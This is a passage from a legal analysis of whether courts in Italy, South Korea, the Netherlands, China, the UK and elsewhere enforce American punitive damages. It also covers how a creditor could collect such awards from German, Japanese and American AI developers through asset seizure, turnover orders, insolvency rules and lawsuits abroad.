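Italy's highest court used to be stricter than Germany's about punitive damages. In 1985 a 15-year-old boy died in Alabama when a car hit his motorcycle and his helmet buckle failed. An Alabama court ordered the Italian manufacturer, Fimez, to pay his mother $1 million without specifying what the money was for. The Venice Court of Appeal concluded from the lack of reasons that the award was punitive and refused to enforce it. Italy's highest court upheld the refusal in 2007.

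The Venice court probably misunderstood Alabama law, which allows only punitive damages for wrongful death. Alabama's courts say this money also consoles relatives and replaces lost earnings, but the mother received none of it in Italy. An Alabama family that won a wrongful-death case against a chatbot maker would risk the same result in any country whose courts refuse awards because they are called punitive. In 2012 the Italian Supreme Court went further and rejected an $8 million award to an injured employee, although the Massachusetts judgment never mentioned punitive damages.

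The court changed course in July 2017, in a case about another defective helmet. Florida courts had ordered the Italian manufacturer, AXO Sport, to reimburse an American company for its settlement of more than $1 million with an injured rider. The Italian court found that the sum was not punitive and enforced the judgments. But it still declared that American punitive damages are "not ontologically incompatible" with Italian law, in Lutzi's translation.

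Italian courts now enforce a punitive award only if it has a legal basis that makes it sufficiently foreseeable and the punitive part is not disproportionate to the compensation or to the wrongdoer's conduct. The money in the 2017 case was compensation, so the ruling gives no example of a punitive sum that passes or fails. Californian awards may not be foreseeable enough, because section 3294 sets no maximum. A creditor would have to persuade Italian judges that the limits from *Gore* and *State Farm* are clear enough.

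### South Korea's statutory multiples

Two companies won a judgment in Hawaii against a defendant in Korea for unfair competition. Their losses were $200,000 and $381,000, and a Hawaii statute tripled them to $600,000 and $1,143,000. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Korean Supreme Court’s Recent Recognition of Treble Damages*, a Korean district court enforced the full award, the Seoul High Court allowed only the actual losses, and in March 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the companies could enforce the full tripled amount.

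The Korean Supreme Court relied on changes in Korean legislation. Since 2011, Korean statutes have let courts award subcontractors and cartel victims up to three times their loss. Later statutes set maximums of three to five times the loss in areas such as personal information, labour, intellectual property and consumer protection. A Korean judge now asks whether the defendant's conduct falls within one of these areas and how far the foreign award exceeds the Korean maximum. It does not matter that Hawaii triples damages automatically while Korean law only sets a maximum, according to the summary in knplawfirm's *Approval of a judgement of a foreign court in Korea* (2022). If a foreign court multiplied the loss by five where Korean law allows at most three, a Korean court might enforce three times the loss, according to Wolters Kluwer.

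This test is easier to apply than the French or Italian one, because a creditor can look up the relevant statute and its ceiling. For AI developers, personal information may matter most, since a developer might train a model on private messages without permission. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) lists the Product Liability Act among Korean laws with multiple damages. Someone injured by a chatbot might rely on that Act, but would first have to convince the court that it covers software.

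Korean courts also enforce very large compensatory awards. In the United States, a machine that lacked the protective equipment required there crushed a 31-year-old man to death. The Korean seller defended the case in Georgia for several years, then gave up, and the court entered a default judgment of about $25 million. To save court fees, the man's estate asked the Korean courts for only $10.36 million, the economic value of his life. According to the Korean firm Barun Law, which represented the estate, the High Court enforced that sum in full and held that an award does not violate public policy merely because a Korean court would have granted less.

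### The Netherlands and China

Dutch courts generally take the German view. In 2021 the court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch held that an American punitive award was incompatible with the fundamental nature of Dutch liability law. But an Amsterdam court had enforced one for €5,000 in 2012. The award's small size may explain the difference, though one lower-court decision is weak support for a general exception for small awards.

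The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court refused to enforce foreign punitive damages in three decisions in March 2022, the same month as the Korean ruling. Chinese courts cannot easily argue that punitive damages are foreign to Chinese law, because the Civil Code provides for them when, for example, a manufacturer knowingly sells a defective product that kills or seriously injures someone. Korea's Supreme Court treated similar domestic statutes as a reason to accept foreign awards.

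### The British statute on multiple damages

English courts award punitive damages themselves, calling them exemplary damages. One ground for them is that the defendant expected to profit from a wrong by more than it would owe in compensation, which might be true of a developer that lied to sell subscriptions. But Parliament has barred enforcement of one kind of American award, and the courts have not settled whether to enforce the others.

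Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 in response to American antitrust suits about conduct outside the United States. Section 5 bars British courts from enforcing a judgment for multiple damages, whatever the subject of the lawsuit. According to Vanleenhove, the bar also covers the compensatory part of the award. The shopkeeper would therefore get none of her $6,000 in England, although a German or Japanese court would probably enforce $2,000 of it. Section 5 would not block the rest of her judgment, because the Court of Appeal held in *Lewis v Eliades* (2003) that a creditor can still enforce separate sums that the American court did not multiply.

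Section 6 lets a defendant that has already paid multiple damages abroad sue to recover the part that exceeds compensation. British companies and foreign companies that do business in the United Kingdom can use it. If the Osaka developer has a London office and has paid the $6,000 in Ohio, it could claim back $4,000 from the shopkeeper. Section 6 does not apply if the developer's main place of business is in the United States, or if the American case concerned only activities there. The developer would also need to find property that an English judgment could reach, which a shopkeeper in Ohio is unlikely to have.

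Ordinary punitive damages fall outside the Act, because the jury chooses the sum directly instead of multiplying a compensatory award. The main authority for enforcing them is a remark by Lord Denning in a 1978 case. A French court had ordered English clothing merchants to pay an extra 10,000 francs for resisting payment of a plain debt, and the English judges enforced the sum as compensation. Lord Denning added that only money payable to a state counts as a penalty, and that enforcing exemplary damages is not contrary to English public policy. The other two judges did not discuss the question, so his view does not bind later courts.

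### The shopkeeper's award in seven countries

The outcomes below are predictions, since none of the leading cases involved an AI developer:

| Country | $100,000 in punitive damages | $6,000 for the tripled fee |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Probably enforceable, at the same ratio as the award of 2001 | Probably enforceable in full |
| France | Probably refused, at nearly twice the ratio that failed in 2010 | $2,000, if she asks for it separately |
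| Italy | Possibly enforceable, if two to one is proportionate | Probably enforceable in full |
| South Korea | Enforceable if a Korean statute allows triple damages for such conduct | Enforceable on the same condition |
| Netherlands | Refused | $2,000, and perhaps the rest because it is small |
| China | Refused | $2,000 |
| United Kingdom | Possibly enforceable, on Lord Denning's view | Nothing |

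Ohio law helps her in Spain and Italy because it generally caps punitive damages at twice the compensation, so the developer could calculate its maximum liability in advance. In South Korea, her compensation and punitive damages together equal three times her loss, the ceiling in many Korean statutes. If she had won $450,000 in punitive damages, nine times her compensation, she would have far less chance of enforcing the award in any of the four countries that accept some punitive awards, although an American court might still uphold it.

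Spain is therefore the best place for her to start. But she cannot use a Spanish enforcement order to seize the developer's property in Germany. EU countries enforce each other's judgments under a common regulation, and in *Owens Bank v Bracco* (1994) the EU Court of Justice held that these rules do not cover proceedings to enforce judgments from non-EU countries. She would have to apply separately in Germany, where the courts would refuse to enforce the punitive part.

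### The Hague Conventions

Article 11 of the 2005 Choice of Court Convention and article 10 of the 2019 Judgments Convention give courts almost the same power to refuse punitive damages. Both articles also require the court to consider whether the damages cover the costs of the lawsuit, which would help American plaintiffs who pay their own lawyers.

The 2005 Convention applies only where the parties agreed that the courts of one country would decide their disputes. It excludes consumer and employment contracts and claims by individuals for personal injury, so in AI cases it would mainly apply to disputes with business customers. Its members include the EU, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Singapore and Switzerland. The 2019 Convention does not require such an agreement. It binds Ukraine, Uruguay, all EU states except Denmark and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom, among others.

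The United States signed the 2005 Convention in 2009 and the 2019 Convention in 2022, but it appears to have ratified neither. Japan does not appear to have signed either. For now, neither treaty helps enforce an American judgment. If the United States joined, Spain could still enforce punitive awards as generously as it does today, because both articles allow courts to refuse enforcement but do not require them to.

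### *Real Madrid v Le Monde*

Courts can also refuse to enforce judgments from other EU countries on public policy grounds. In 2006 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article linking Real Madrid to a doctor at the centre of a doping scandal. Spanish courts found it defamatory and ordered the publisher and its journalist to pay the club €300,000 and a member of its medical team €30,000. Interest and costs raised the totals to €390,000 and €33,000, the figures given in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Liberté d'expression* (2024). In 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgments because they would deter journalists.

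On 4 October 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a court must refuse enforcement that would manifestly breach the freedom of the press. *Compensation, y nada más* (2024) explains that damages can have this effect if they exceed the actual loss or are large relative to the defendant's resources. The French judges may compare the award with French ones, but they may not decide on that basis alone or reassess the harm or the seriousness of the fault. They must enforce any part of the award that is not manifestly disproportionate.

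Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser, had suggested criteria for when an award is manifestly unreasonable, which Massa (2026) sets out in *Libre circulación de resoluciones judiciales, prohibición de revisión en cuanto al fondo*. Under these criteria, an award against an individual is manifestly unreasonable if the person would need years to pay it or if it equals several dozen times the minimum wage, and an award against a company is manifestly unreasonable if it threatens the company's economic foundations.

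In May 2025 the Cour de cassation overturned the Paris refusal because the Court of Appeal had reassessed the harm, failed to properly establish what the defendants could afford, and judged the awards together instead of separately for each defendant. The case went back to Paris, where there appears to be no new decision. Marchadier (2025), in *French Supreme Court Rules after Preliminary Ruling*, doubts that judges can easily tell where a high award becomes manifestly disproportionate. They will have to set that limit as a figure, because only the amount above it is unenforceable.

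AI developers could rarely use this ruling because it protects the press, and a company sued over its chatbot's false claim that someone committed a crime is not defending journalism. A newspaper that offers a chatbot based on its own reporting would have a better argument. The test of resources would also rarely help the largest developers, since few damages awards could threaten their survival.

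### Punitive damages from arbitrators

Many AI services' terms require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and American arbitrators can award punitive damages. In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an arbitral award of $400,000 in punitive damages against a securities firm because the customers' contract did not clearly exclude them. AI companies' terms often exclude punitive damages, so a customer may first have to show that the exclusion is invalid.

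A customer who gets past that obstacle can rely on the New York Convention of 1958, which requires its members, including the United States, Germany and Japan, to enforce arbitral awards from other member countries. But article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. German and Japanese courts would probably refuse to enforce the punitive part, because their objection to punitive damages applies whether a jury or an arbitrator awards them. There appears to be no German or Japanese ruling on this point.

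Wolters Kluwer expects South Korean courts to treat arbitral awards like the Hawaiian judgment and look for a matching Korean statute. Korea's Supreme Court has already enforced a Dutch arbitral award that ordered a manufacturer to transfer patents and pay a daily sum until it did, according to Yulchon's *First Supreme Court Decision Allowing Enforcement of Arbitral Award* (2018). The decision gives only limited support for enforcing punitive damages, because the manufacturer could avoid the daily payments by transferring the patents.

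In countries that test whether punitive damages are proportionate, an arbitral award may be harder to enforce than a court judgment. A federal appeals court held in *Davis v. Prudential Securities* (1995) that the constitutional limits on punitive damages do not apply to private arbitration. A Spanish or Italian judge therefore could not assume that an American court had already checked the amount.

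Arbitrators in the United States also often award a single sum without giving reasons. A foreign court may treat that sum as punitive, as Italian courts did before 2017. A customer who expects to collect abroad should ask the arbitrator to state the compensatory amount separately.

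## Working out how much can be collected from an AI developer

The winner of a $100 million award against an AI developer may collect the whole sum or only a tenth of it, depending mostly on how much property the developer has within reach of American courts. The order of collection can also change the amount collected, by as much as $10 million against a Japanese developer.

### The debtor and its property

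The first step is to identify which company the judgment names, because a parent company and its subsidiary do not owe each other's debts. A plaintiff who expects a large award therefore has a reason to sue the company that owns the assets, if the American court has jurisdiction over it.

The next step is to list what that company owns in each country. Suppose a Californian court has ordered an Osaka AI developer to pay $10 million in compensatory damages and $90 million in punitive damages. The developer sells to American businesses and owns a small sales company in Delaware:

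| Property of the Osaka developer | Value | Where the creditor can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Account at a San Francisco bank | $12 million | California |
| Unpaid invoices of American customers | $10 million | California or the customers' home states |
| US patents | $5 million | United States, by court order |
| Shares in the Delaware sales company | $3 million | Delaware |
| Accounts and buildings in Osaka | $80 million | Japan, up to $10 million |

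The American property is worth $30 million. The Delaware company's bank account is not on the list because that company does not owe the debt, although money in the account makes the company's shares more valuable. An account in Madrid or Seoul would be on the list, since Spanish and Korean courts can enforce some punitive awards. An account in Greece might be too. According to Elbalti, the Greek Supreme Court refused to enforce a punitive award in 1999 but said that such damages may be acceptable if they are not excessive.

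### Seizing property in the United States

An officer can seize a bank balance by serving an order on the bank, and an unpaid invoice in much the same way, by serving the customer who owes it. In California a judge can also order the debtor to assign future income to the creditor, including royalties and payments due from a patent or copyright. Such an order is useful against an AI developer because usage fees keep coming in after the bank account is empty. An American company that pays the Osaka developer every month for access to its model could end up paying the creditor instead.

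A court can order the developer to sign over its US patents. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, are much less useful to the creditor. If a copy is on a server in Virginia, the creditor might try to sell it, but the developer would still have its copy in Osaka, and secret weights lose much of their value once competitors have them. If the developer has published the weights, the creditor has nothing to sell.

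Delaware law treats the shares of a Delaware corporation as present in Delaware, wherever their owner is. Venezuela's creditors used this rule to force an auction of the shares in the company that owns the oil refiner Citgo. Foreign technology companies often set up a Delaware subsidiary to employ American staff, and the parent's creditors can seize the subsidiary's shares even if the parent has no American bank account.

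### Orders to bring property into New York

American officers cannot seize a bank account in Osaka, but a New York judge may be able to order the developer to bring the money to the United States. The leading case on this power began in 1993, when a federal court in Maryland gave Lee Koehler a default judgment of $2,096,343 against his former business partner David Dodwell, who lived in Bermuda. Dodwell had pledged his shares in a Bermudian company as security for a loan from the Bank of Bermuda, which kept the certificates in Bermuda. Koehler registered the judgment in New York and obtained an order requiring the bank to deliver the certificates or their value.

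The bank disputed the court's jurisdiction for about ten years and then conceded it. In 2004 it revealed that it no longer had the certificates. The loan had ended, and the bank had transferred the shares in July 1994, despite the order, to a company that existed for Dodwell's benefit. A federal judge then dismissed Koehler's claim, partly because the shares had never been in New York, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court what state law allowed.

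The New York Court of Appeals ruled for Koehler in *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda Ltd* (2009) by distinguishing attachment from turnover orders. Attachment, which freezes a defendant's property before judgment, acts on the property itself, so the property must be in the state. A turnover order, issued after judgment, requires a person to hand something over, so the court needs jurisdiction only over that person. Disobeying a turnover order is contempt of court. The legislature had put no territorial limit in the statute, and the majority declined to add one. The Second Circuit, in its own *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda Ltd* (2009), confirmed that the 1993 order had been valid and noted that the ruling covers debtors as well as third parties who hold property for them.

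The vote was four to three (Berger 2009, *New York Court of Appeals Permits Extraterritorial Seizure of Assets*). The dissenters objected that the creditor, the debtor and the property were all outside New York, and argued that the result was probably unconstitutional (Crowell & Moring, *New York Courts Compel Third-Party Garnishee to Bring Debtor’s Out-of-State Assets*). Their objection has less force when the court already has jurisdiction over the debtor and directs the order to the debtor itself, because the order then only makes the debtor pay what it owes.

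Judge Loretta Preska applied *Koehler* on a much larger scale when she ordered Argentina to transfer its shares in the oil company YPF to a bank in New York, which was to pass them on to Argentina's creditors. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Orders Argentina to Transfer Shares to Satisfy Judgments*, she found that Argentina possessed the shares under the New York statute. Argentina appealed. On the same reasoning, a judge could order an American AI developer to hand over its shares in a German or Japanese subsidiary.

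The Osaka developer is harder to reach. Its creditor won in California, so she would have to register the judgment in New York and show that courts there have jurisdiction over the developer. Since 2014 the US Supreme Court has largely confined general jurisdiction, the power to hear any claim against a company, to the places where the company is incorporated or has its main office, so some sales to New Yorkers might not be enough. Even with jurisdiction, the threat of contempt works only on a company with something to lose in the United States, because a Japanese court would be very unlikely to collect an American contempt fine. The developer might bring over the missing $70 million if it wants to keep its American customers, but otherwise it could ignore the order.

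### Finding the accounts

A creditor has to know that an account exists before she can claim it. After Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, the investment firm NML Capital rejected the reduced terms that most bondholders accepted. It won eleven lawsuits in New York, but Argentina did not pay the roughly $2.5 billion it owed. In 2010 NML subpoenaed Bank of America and an Argentine bank with a New York branch for records of Argentina's accounts, balances and transfers around the world.

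In *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital, Ltd.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute on the immunity of foreign states does not protect them from court-ordered disclosure of their assets worldwide. The Court only assumed that judges may order such disclosure in cases against ordinary debtors, such as AI companies, because Argentina had not properly raised the point. Judges will probably follow that assumption, but a developer could still contest it.

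In his majority opinion, Justice Scalia also notes that American courts generally have no power to seize property in other countries. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2014) describes this as hard to reconcile with the result, because the federal rule allows disclosure in aid of enforcing an American judgment, and it is not obvious how a list of property the courts cannot seize would help. *Koehler* provides part of the answer, because a New York judge who learns of a foreign account may be able to order the money brought into the state.

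The trial judge in *NML* set a sensible limit by excluding property in Argentina, where no court would have allowed a seizure. The Osaka developer might argue that its Japanese accounts are just as irrelevant. That argument should fail while any compensation is unpaid, because Japanese courts would enforce that part of the judgment. Once the creditor has received her $10 million in compensation, the argument is much stronger, unless she can still get a turnover order.

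### Banks, branches and subsidiaries

*Koehler* made banks attractive targets for creditors, because a large bank may have a New York office and hold a debtor's money elsewhere. For this reason, Chambers describes New York's remedies as potentially global. But New York's highest court soon narrowed those remedies.

In 2013 the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, was trying to collect from a couple named Millard, who it thought had money with a Caribbean subsidiary of the Canadian bank CIBC. It asked for an order against CIBC, which had a New York branch. According to Justia's *Commonwealth of N. Mariana Islands v. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* (2013), the court refused because a bank must itself have actual possession or custody of the assets, and a subsidiary's possession is not enough. The New York Appellate Digest (2013) quotes the passage in which Judge Rivera drew this conclusion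 from the legislature's omission of the word "control" from the provision.

A year later the court upheld the "separate entity" rule, which treats each foreign branch of a bank as a separate bank. Schlam Stone's *Separate Entity Rule Prevents Garnishment of Assets in Foreign Bank* (2014) reports that Motorola had won $2.1 billion in compensatory damages and $1 billion in punitive damages, and served an order on the New York branch of Standard Chartered. The bank found about $30 million linked to the debtors, but the money was in the United Arab Emirates. Under the ruling, summarised in Justia's *Motorola Credit Corp. v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), the New York branch could not be made to freeze it. Likewise, a Japanese bank's New York branch could not be made to freeze the Osaka developer's money if it were held at a branch in Japan.

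Creditors can still use a foreign bank's New York branch to get information. In *Vera v. Republic of Cuba* (2015), the Second Circuit left in place an order requiring a foreign bank with such a branch to disclose the debtor's assets at the bank's branches abroad, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The judgment against Cuba later failed for unrelated reasons.

Victims of Iranian-backed terrorism also sought $1.68 billion that Clearstream, a Luxembourg financial company, held for Iran's central bank. Chambers reports that in 2024, in *Peterson v. Bank Markazi*, the Second Circuit allowed jurisdiction over Clearstream because payments into the central bank's account had passed through an account that Clearstream kept in New York. The court found no jurisdiction over the claim against the central bank itself.

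Dollar payments often pass through New York, so the same theory might reach a German bank that holds a Munich developer's American income. If an American judge ordered the bank to pay punitive damages from the developer's account and it complied, a German court might hold that it still owed the developer the money. The judge would probably have to weigh that risk before making the order.

### When the developer is insolvent

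The figures so far apply only if the developer can pay everyone it owes. If it files for bankruptcy in the United States, creditors have to stop collecting individually. In a liquidation, the Bankruptcy Code ranks punitive damages behind the claims of ordinary unsecured creditors. An insolvent American developer might therefore pay victims part of their compensation and none of their punitive damages. That is close to what the German court wanted when it worried about claimants competing for the same assets.

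A Japanese or German developer would normally file for insolvency at home. Its administrator could then ask an American bankruptcy court to recognise the foreign proceedings, which would stop the creditor from seizing the San Francisco account. The creditor therefore has a reason not to wait years before seizing American property.

AI developers can owe their suppliers very large sums. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that a single equipment lease commits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements. If the developer became insolvent, a supplier with a claim of that size would be paid alongside the people seeking compensation and ahead of anyone seeking punitive damages. Insurance might not cover the shortfall,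 since Anthropic warns investors that losses from a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

### Collecting $100 million

An American developer with enough property at home pays the full $100 million, so its creditor never needs a foreign court. The Osaka developer has $30 million in the United States, so its creditor has a choice.

If she starts in the United States, she collects $30 million. Under the crediting rule Japan's Supreme Court set in 2021, a Japanese court counts that money against the compensation first, so the $10 million is fully paid and she can collect nothing in Osaka. If she starts in Osaka, she collects the $10 million there. That leaves $90 million of the judgment unpaid, so she can then collect the $30 million in California, for a total of $40 million.

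No Japanese court appears to have ruled on the second route. If Japanese courts allow it, the totals for different amounts of American property are as follows, leaving out interest and costs and assuming at least $10 million in Japan:

| American property within reach | Total if she starts in the United States | Total if she starts in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
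| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $30 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| $95 million | $95 million | $100 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The first $10 million the plaintiff collects in the United States does not increase her total, because each dollar reduces the amount she can collect in Osaka by a dollar.

Starting in Japan takes longer, and the developer can spend or move its American money in the meantime. When the developer has $30 million in the United States, starting in Japan brings in more only if she expects to lose less than a third of that property while she waits. California allows a creditor to register a lien, a claim against specific property, on business assets such as invoices and equipment. A lien reduces the risk of loss but doesn't bring in any money. The 2021 ruling concerned payments, so a lien alone should not reduce what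 she can collect in Osaka, although this is also an inference.

The developer has the opposite interest. If it pays her $10 million from its San Francisco account straight after the verdict, Japanese courts would treat the compensation as paid, and she could collect only the remaining $20 million in the United States. The developer again pays $30 million in total. She might refuse the part-payment for that reason.

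The developer can lose this protection by appealing. In California, appealing a money judgment does not by itself stop the creditor from collecting. To prevent collection, the developer has to provide security, usually an insurer's bond for one and a half times the judgment, which here is $150 million. The insurer would want collateral, and most of it would have to come from the developer's assets in Osaka. If the appeal failed, the creditor could collect all $100 million from the insurer in California without going to a Japanese court. Without a bond, the developer could still appeal, but the creditor could seize the $30 million in the meantime.

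### Whether Germany credits payments in the same way

No published German decision appears to settle how a payment in the United States affects how much a creditor can enforce in Germany. The 1992 refusal to enforce punitive damages suggests that the payment would reduce the compensatory part, as in Japan, because a German judge who gives the punitive part no effect has no punitive debt to set the payment against.

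The other answer is also defensible. German law does not protect a German company's American assets, so a judge could accept that the money was properly collected under American law and consider only what remains unpaid. Californian law credits a payment to interest and then to principal, without separating compensatory from punitive damages. On that view, a creditor who has collected $30 million is still owed $70 million and can enforce up to $10 million of it in Germany.

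Section 366 of the German Civil Code, which governs payments by a debtor with several debts, would support the same result if it applied. Unless the debtor chooses otherwise, a payment goes first to debts that are due and, among those, to the one that is less secure for the creditor. A debt that no German court will enforce is surely the less secure. But the section was written for debts under German law, and a court might hesitate to apply it in a way that helps a creditor collect punitive damages.

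A Munich developer with $30 million in the United States would therefore pay $30 million under the Japanese approach and $40 million under the other. A creditor who can wait could avoid the dispute by collecting in Germany first, because there would be no earlier payment to credit.

### Where real developers stand

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California and offices in Germany and Japan. A single award is very unlikely to exhaust their American assets, so a creditor would not need to collect abroad. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its address, so courts in Delaware and California have general jurisdiction over it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its funds on hand at $131 billion, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. *Anthropic's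 financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that, among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June. The $100 million in the example is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's funds on hand and equals about 27 hours of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI depends more on its investors than Google does. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, so the award would equal about one day's spending. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation in June 2026 at $852 billion. OpenAI could still pay a punitive award while investors keep funding it, but its creditors would have more reason to worry about bankruptcy than Google's would.

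The refusals to enforce punitive damages change the total only for German and Japanese developers with American business. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, has American business customers and announced its first US office, in Austin, in 2024. A creditor would probably try early on to collect what those customers owe DeepL. Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators, is based in Freiburg but has a laboratory in San Francisco, and its licence for one of its best-known models names an American corporation, Black Forest Labs Inc. A creditor with a judgment against that corporation could reach everything it owns, including any shares in a German subsidiary. The German headquarters alone is therefore weak evidence of how well public policy protects the company.

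Sakana AI of Tokyo has American investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, but its announced customers are mainly Japanese institutions such as the bank MUFG. Money from American investors is a Japanese asset if it is held in a Tokyo account. Unless Sakana holds more assets in the United States than its business suggests, it is closer to the developer in the first row of the table, which pays $10 million.

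Some publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have little or nothing in the United States. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is the best-known example. Others are not businesses, such as LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, and LLM-jp, a project that Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads. Free downloads create no customer debts that a creditor could seize. Other open-weight publishers do have US assets that a creditor could collect from. Alibaba, for example, publishes many of its Qwen models and also runs cloud data centres in the United States.

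An American harmed by an open-weight model may collect more by suing the American business that used it than by suing the model's German or Japanese publisher. If the publisher has no American customers, the American court may lack jurisdiction over it, and a German or Japanese court would then refuse to enforce the compensatory damages as well as the punitive damages.

### Settlements and itemised verdicts

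The amount that a creditor can collect also affects cases that never reach a verdict. Assume that the plaintiff has a 30 per cent chance of winning the $100 million award, and ignore costs on both sides:

| Defendant | Collectible after a win | Value of the claim before trial |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | $100 million | $30 million |
| Osaka developer with $30 million in the United States | $30 million to $40 million | $9 million to $12 million |
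| Osaka developer with nothing in the United States | $10 million | $3 million |

The claims rest on the same injury and evidence, but a sensible American defendant would offer about ten times as much as the developer with no assets in the United States. The plaintiff may not find a lawyer to sue that developer. A 40 per cent share of $3 million is $1.2 million, and the lawyer would have to pay for experts, years of document review and two sets of proceedings out of that. Some people with good claims for compensation would get nothing because the punitive damages that normally attract lawyers cannot be collected in Osaka.

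How the jury divides its award matters most in these cases. Suppose the jury still awards $100 million, but $30 million is for compensation and $70 million is for punishment. Against a developer with no assets in the United States, the collectible sum rises from $10 million to $30 million. Against the developer with $30 million there, it rises from $40 million to $60 million if the creditor starts collecting in Japan, but stays at $30 million if she starts in the United States. The split doesn't change how much she can collect from OpenAI. A plaintiff suing a foreign developer should therefore spend more of the trial proving future care, lost earnings and distress, and should ask for a verdict form that lists each item.

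The developer's lawyers have the opposite incentive but cannot easily act on it. They can argue for a smaller compensatory award, as is normal, but to argue that more of the money should count as punishment, they would have to concede despicable conduct in front of the jury.

### Keeping property out of reach

Foreign developers have an incentive to keep as few assets as possible in the United States. The Osaka company could transfer its American revenue to Japan every night, rent its servers, register its patents in the name of a Japanese affiliate and sell through an American reseller that pays in advance. These arrangements are common, and companies make most of them for reasons of tax or convenience. Every $1 million that the company keeps out of the United States reduces its exposure to punitive damages by $1 million.

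American state courts can reverse transfers that a debtor made to frustrate its creditors, generally for four years afterwards. A company that empties its American accounts in the month of the verdict therefore risks a second lawsuit, though one that has always banked in Osaka has little to worry about. Payments from enterprise customers are also harder to hide than bank balances, because a large American company that owes $5 million a year for a model is easy to find and will obey a court order.

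The strategy hardly works for an American developer. Anthropic would have to keep more than 99.9 per cent of its cash out of reach before a $100 million award exceeded the rest, and a court with jurisdiction over the parent could order some of that cash back or take the shares in the foreign company that held it. Moving the parent company to Munich or Tokyo would also mean moving its contracts, staff and owners, which is not worth doing to save $90 million on an award that may never come.

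### Whether the American market is too valuable to leave

This reply to worries about asset flight holds for the largest developers. A company that earns billions from Americans will pay a $90 million punitive award and continue operating. The reply is less convincing for foreign developers in the middle group, because they can keep selling to Americans without holding much money in the United States.

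But the unpaid part of the award gives them a reason to pay. After losing its $30 million, the Osaka developer still owes $70 million in California. That debt bears interest at 10 per cent, or $7 million a year, and the creditor can renew the judgment every ten years. She can seize every new American invoice and bank deposit. A new Delaware subsidiary would not solve the problem, since she could take the developer's shares in it.

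Whether the developer pays then depends on what it expects to earn in the United States. With American profits of $40 million a year, it would probably pay or negotiate a discount, and the protection of Japanese public policy would have given it only time and some bargaining power. With profits of $3 million a year, less than half the annual interest on what it owes, it would do better to stay out of the American market. A middle-sized developer might settle for about $20 million, on top of what it had already lost, to be able to sell in the United States again.

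No AI developer appears to have left the United States because of a punitive award yet. The market argument also does not apply to a publisher that earns no money from Americans. An American victim can expect to collect at most the compensatory damages from LAION or a small Japanese laboratory that gives its weights away.

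## Suing an AI developer in Germany or Japan instead

A victim can avoid the dispute over enforcement by suing in the developer's home country. If a Munich court orders a Munich developer to pay, court officers can seize its German accounts without any public policy test, and other EU countries will enforce the judgment too. Jurisdiction is rarely a problem. EU rules let a plaintiff from anywhere sue a company where it has its seat, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2005 that a court there may not refuse the case because a court outside the EU would be more convenient. Japanese courts also have jurisdiction over companies with their principal office in Japan, according to the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which Japan's economy ministry (METI) issued for disputes about AI. A Japanese judge can still dismiss a case in special circumstances, such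 as when hearing it in Japan would be unfair to one side.

A plaintiff who sues in Germany or Japan gives up the American jury, American discovery and, usually, a lawyer who works only for a share of the award. American law may still apply to her claim, because German and Japanese courts often apply foreign law.

### Californian law in a Munich courtroom

Suppose a Munich developer's health chatbot tells a user in California to combine two medicines, and she suffers liver damage. The EU's Rome II Regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), determines which country's law a German judge applies to a tort. For defective products, article 5 usually points to the law of the place where the victim lives, if the developer sold the product there and could have foreseen that. For most other torts, article 4 points to the law of the place where the damage occurred. Both articles lead to California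 here, so Californian law decides whether the developer is liable, which losses count and how to value them. It also allows punitive damages.

Article 26 lets the court refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with its public policy. Recital 32, in the introduction to the regulation, gives punitive damages "of an excessive nature" as a possible example, depending on the case and the legal order of the court's country. *An Attempt at Formulating Guidelines* (2017), a book chapter for European judges dealing with US punitive damages, uses the recital to interpret article 26.

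The European Commission's 2003 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)427* (2003), was stricter than the final text. Its article 24 declared non-compensatory damages contrary to public policy throughout the Community. Under the final text, a Spanish judge could in theory award moderate punitive damages under Californian law, but a German judge almost certainly would not. Courts are usually more willing to enforce a foreign judgment than to apply a foreign rule themselves, so a court that refuses to enforce punitive damages is even less likely to award them.

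Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy, so German courts apply article 40 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code. Suppose the chatbot generates a false claim that a Californian teacher has a criminal conviction. German law applies because the developer acted in Germany, unless the teacher chooses the law of the place where she suffered the harm. If she chooses Californian law, article 40(3) bars any part of her claim that goes substantially beyond what adequate compensation requires or obviously serves a purpose other than compensation.

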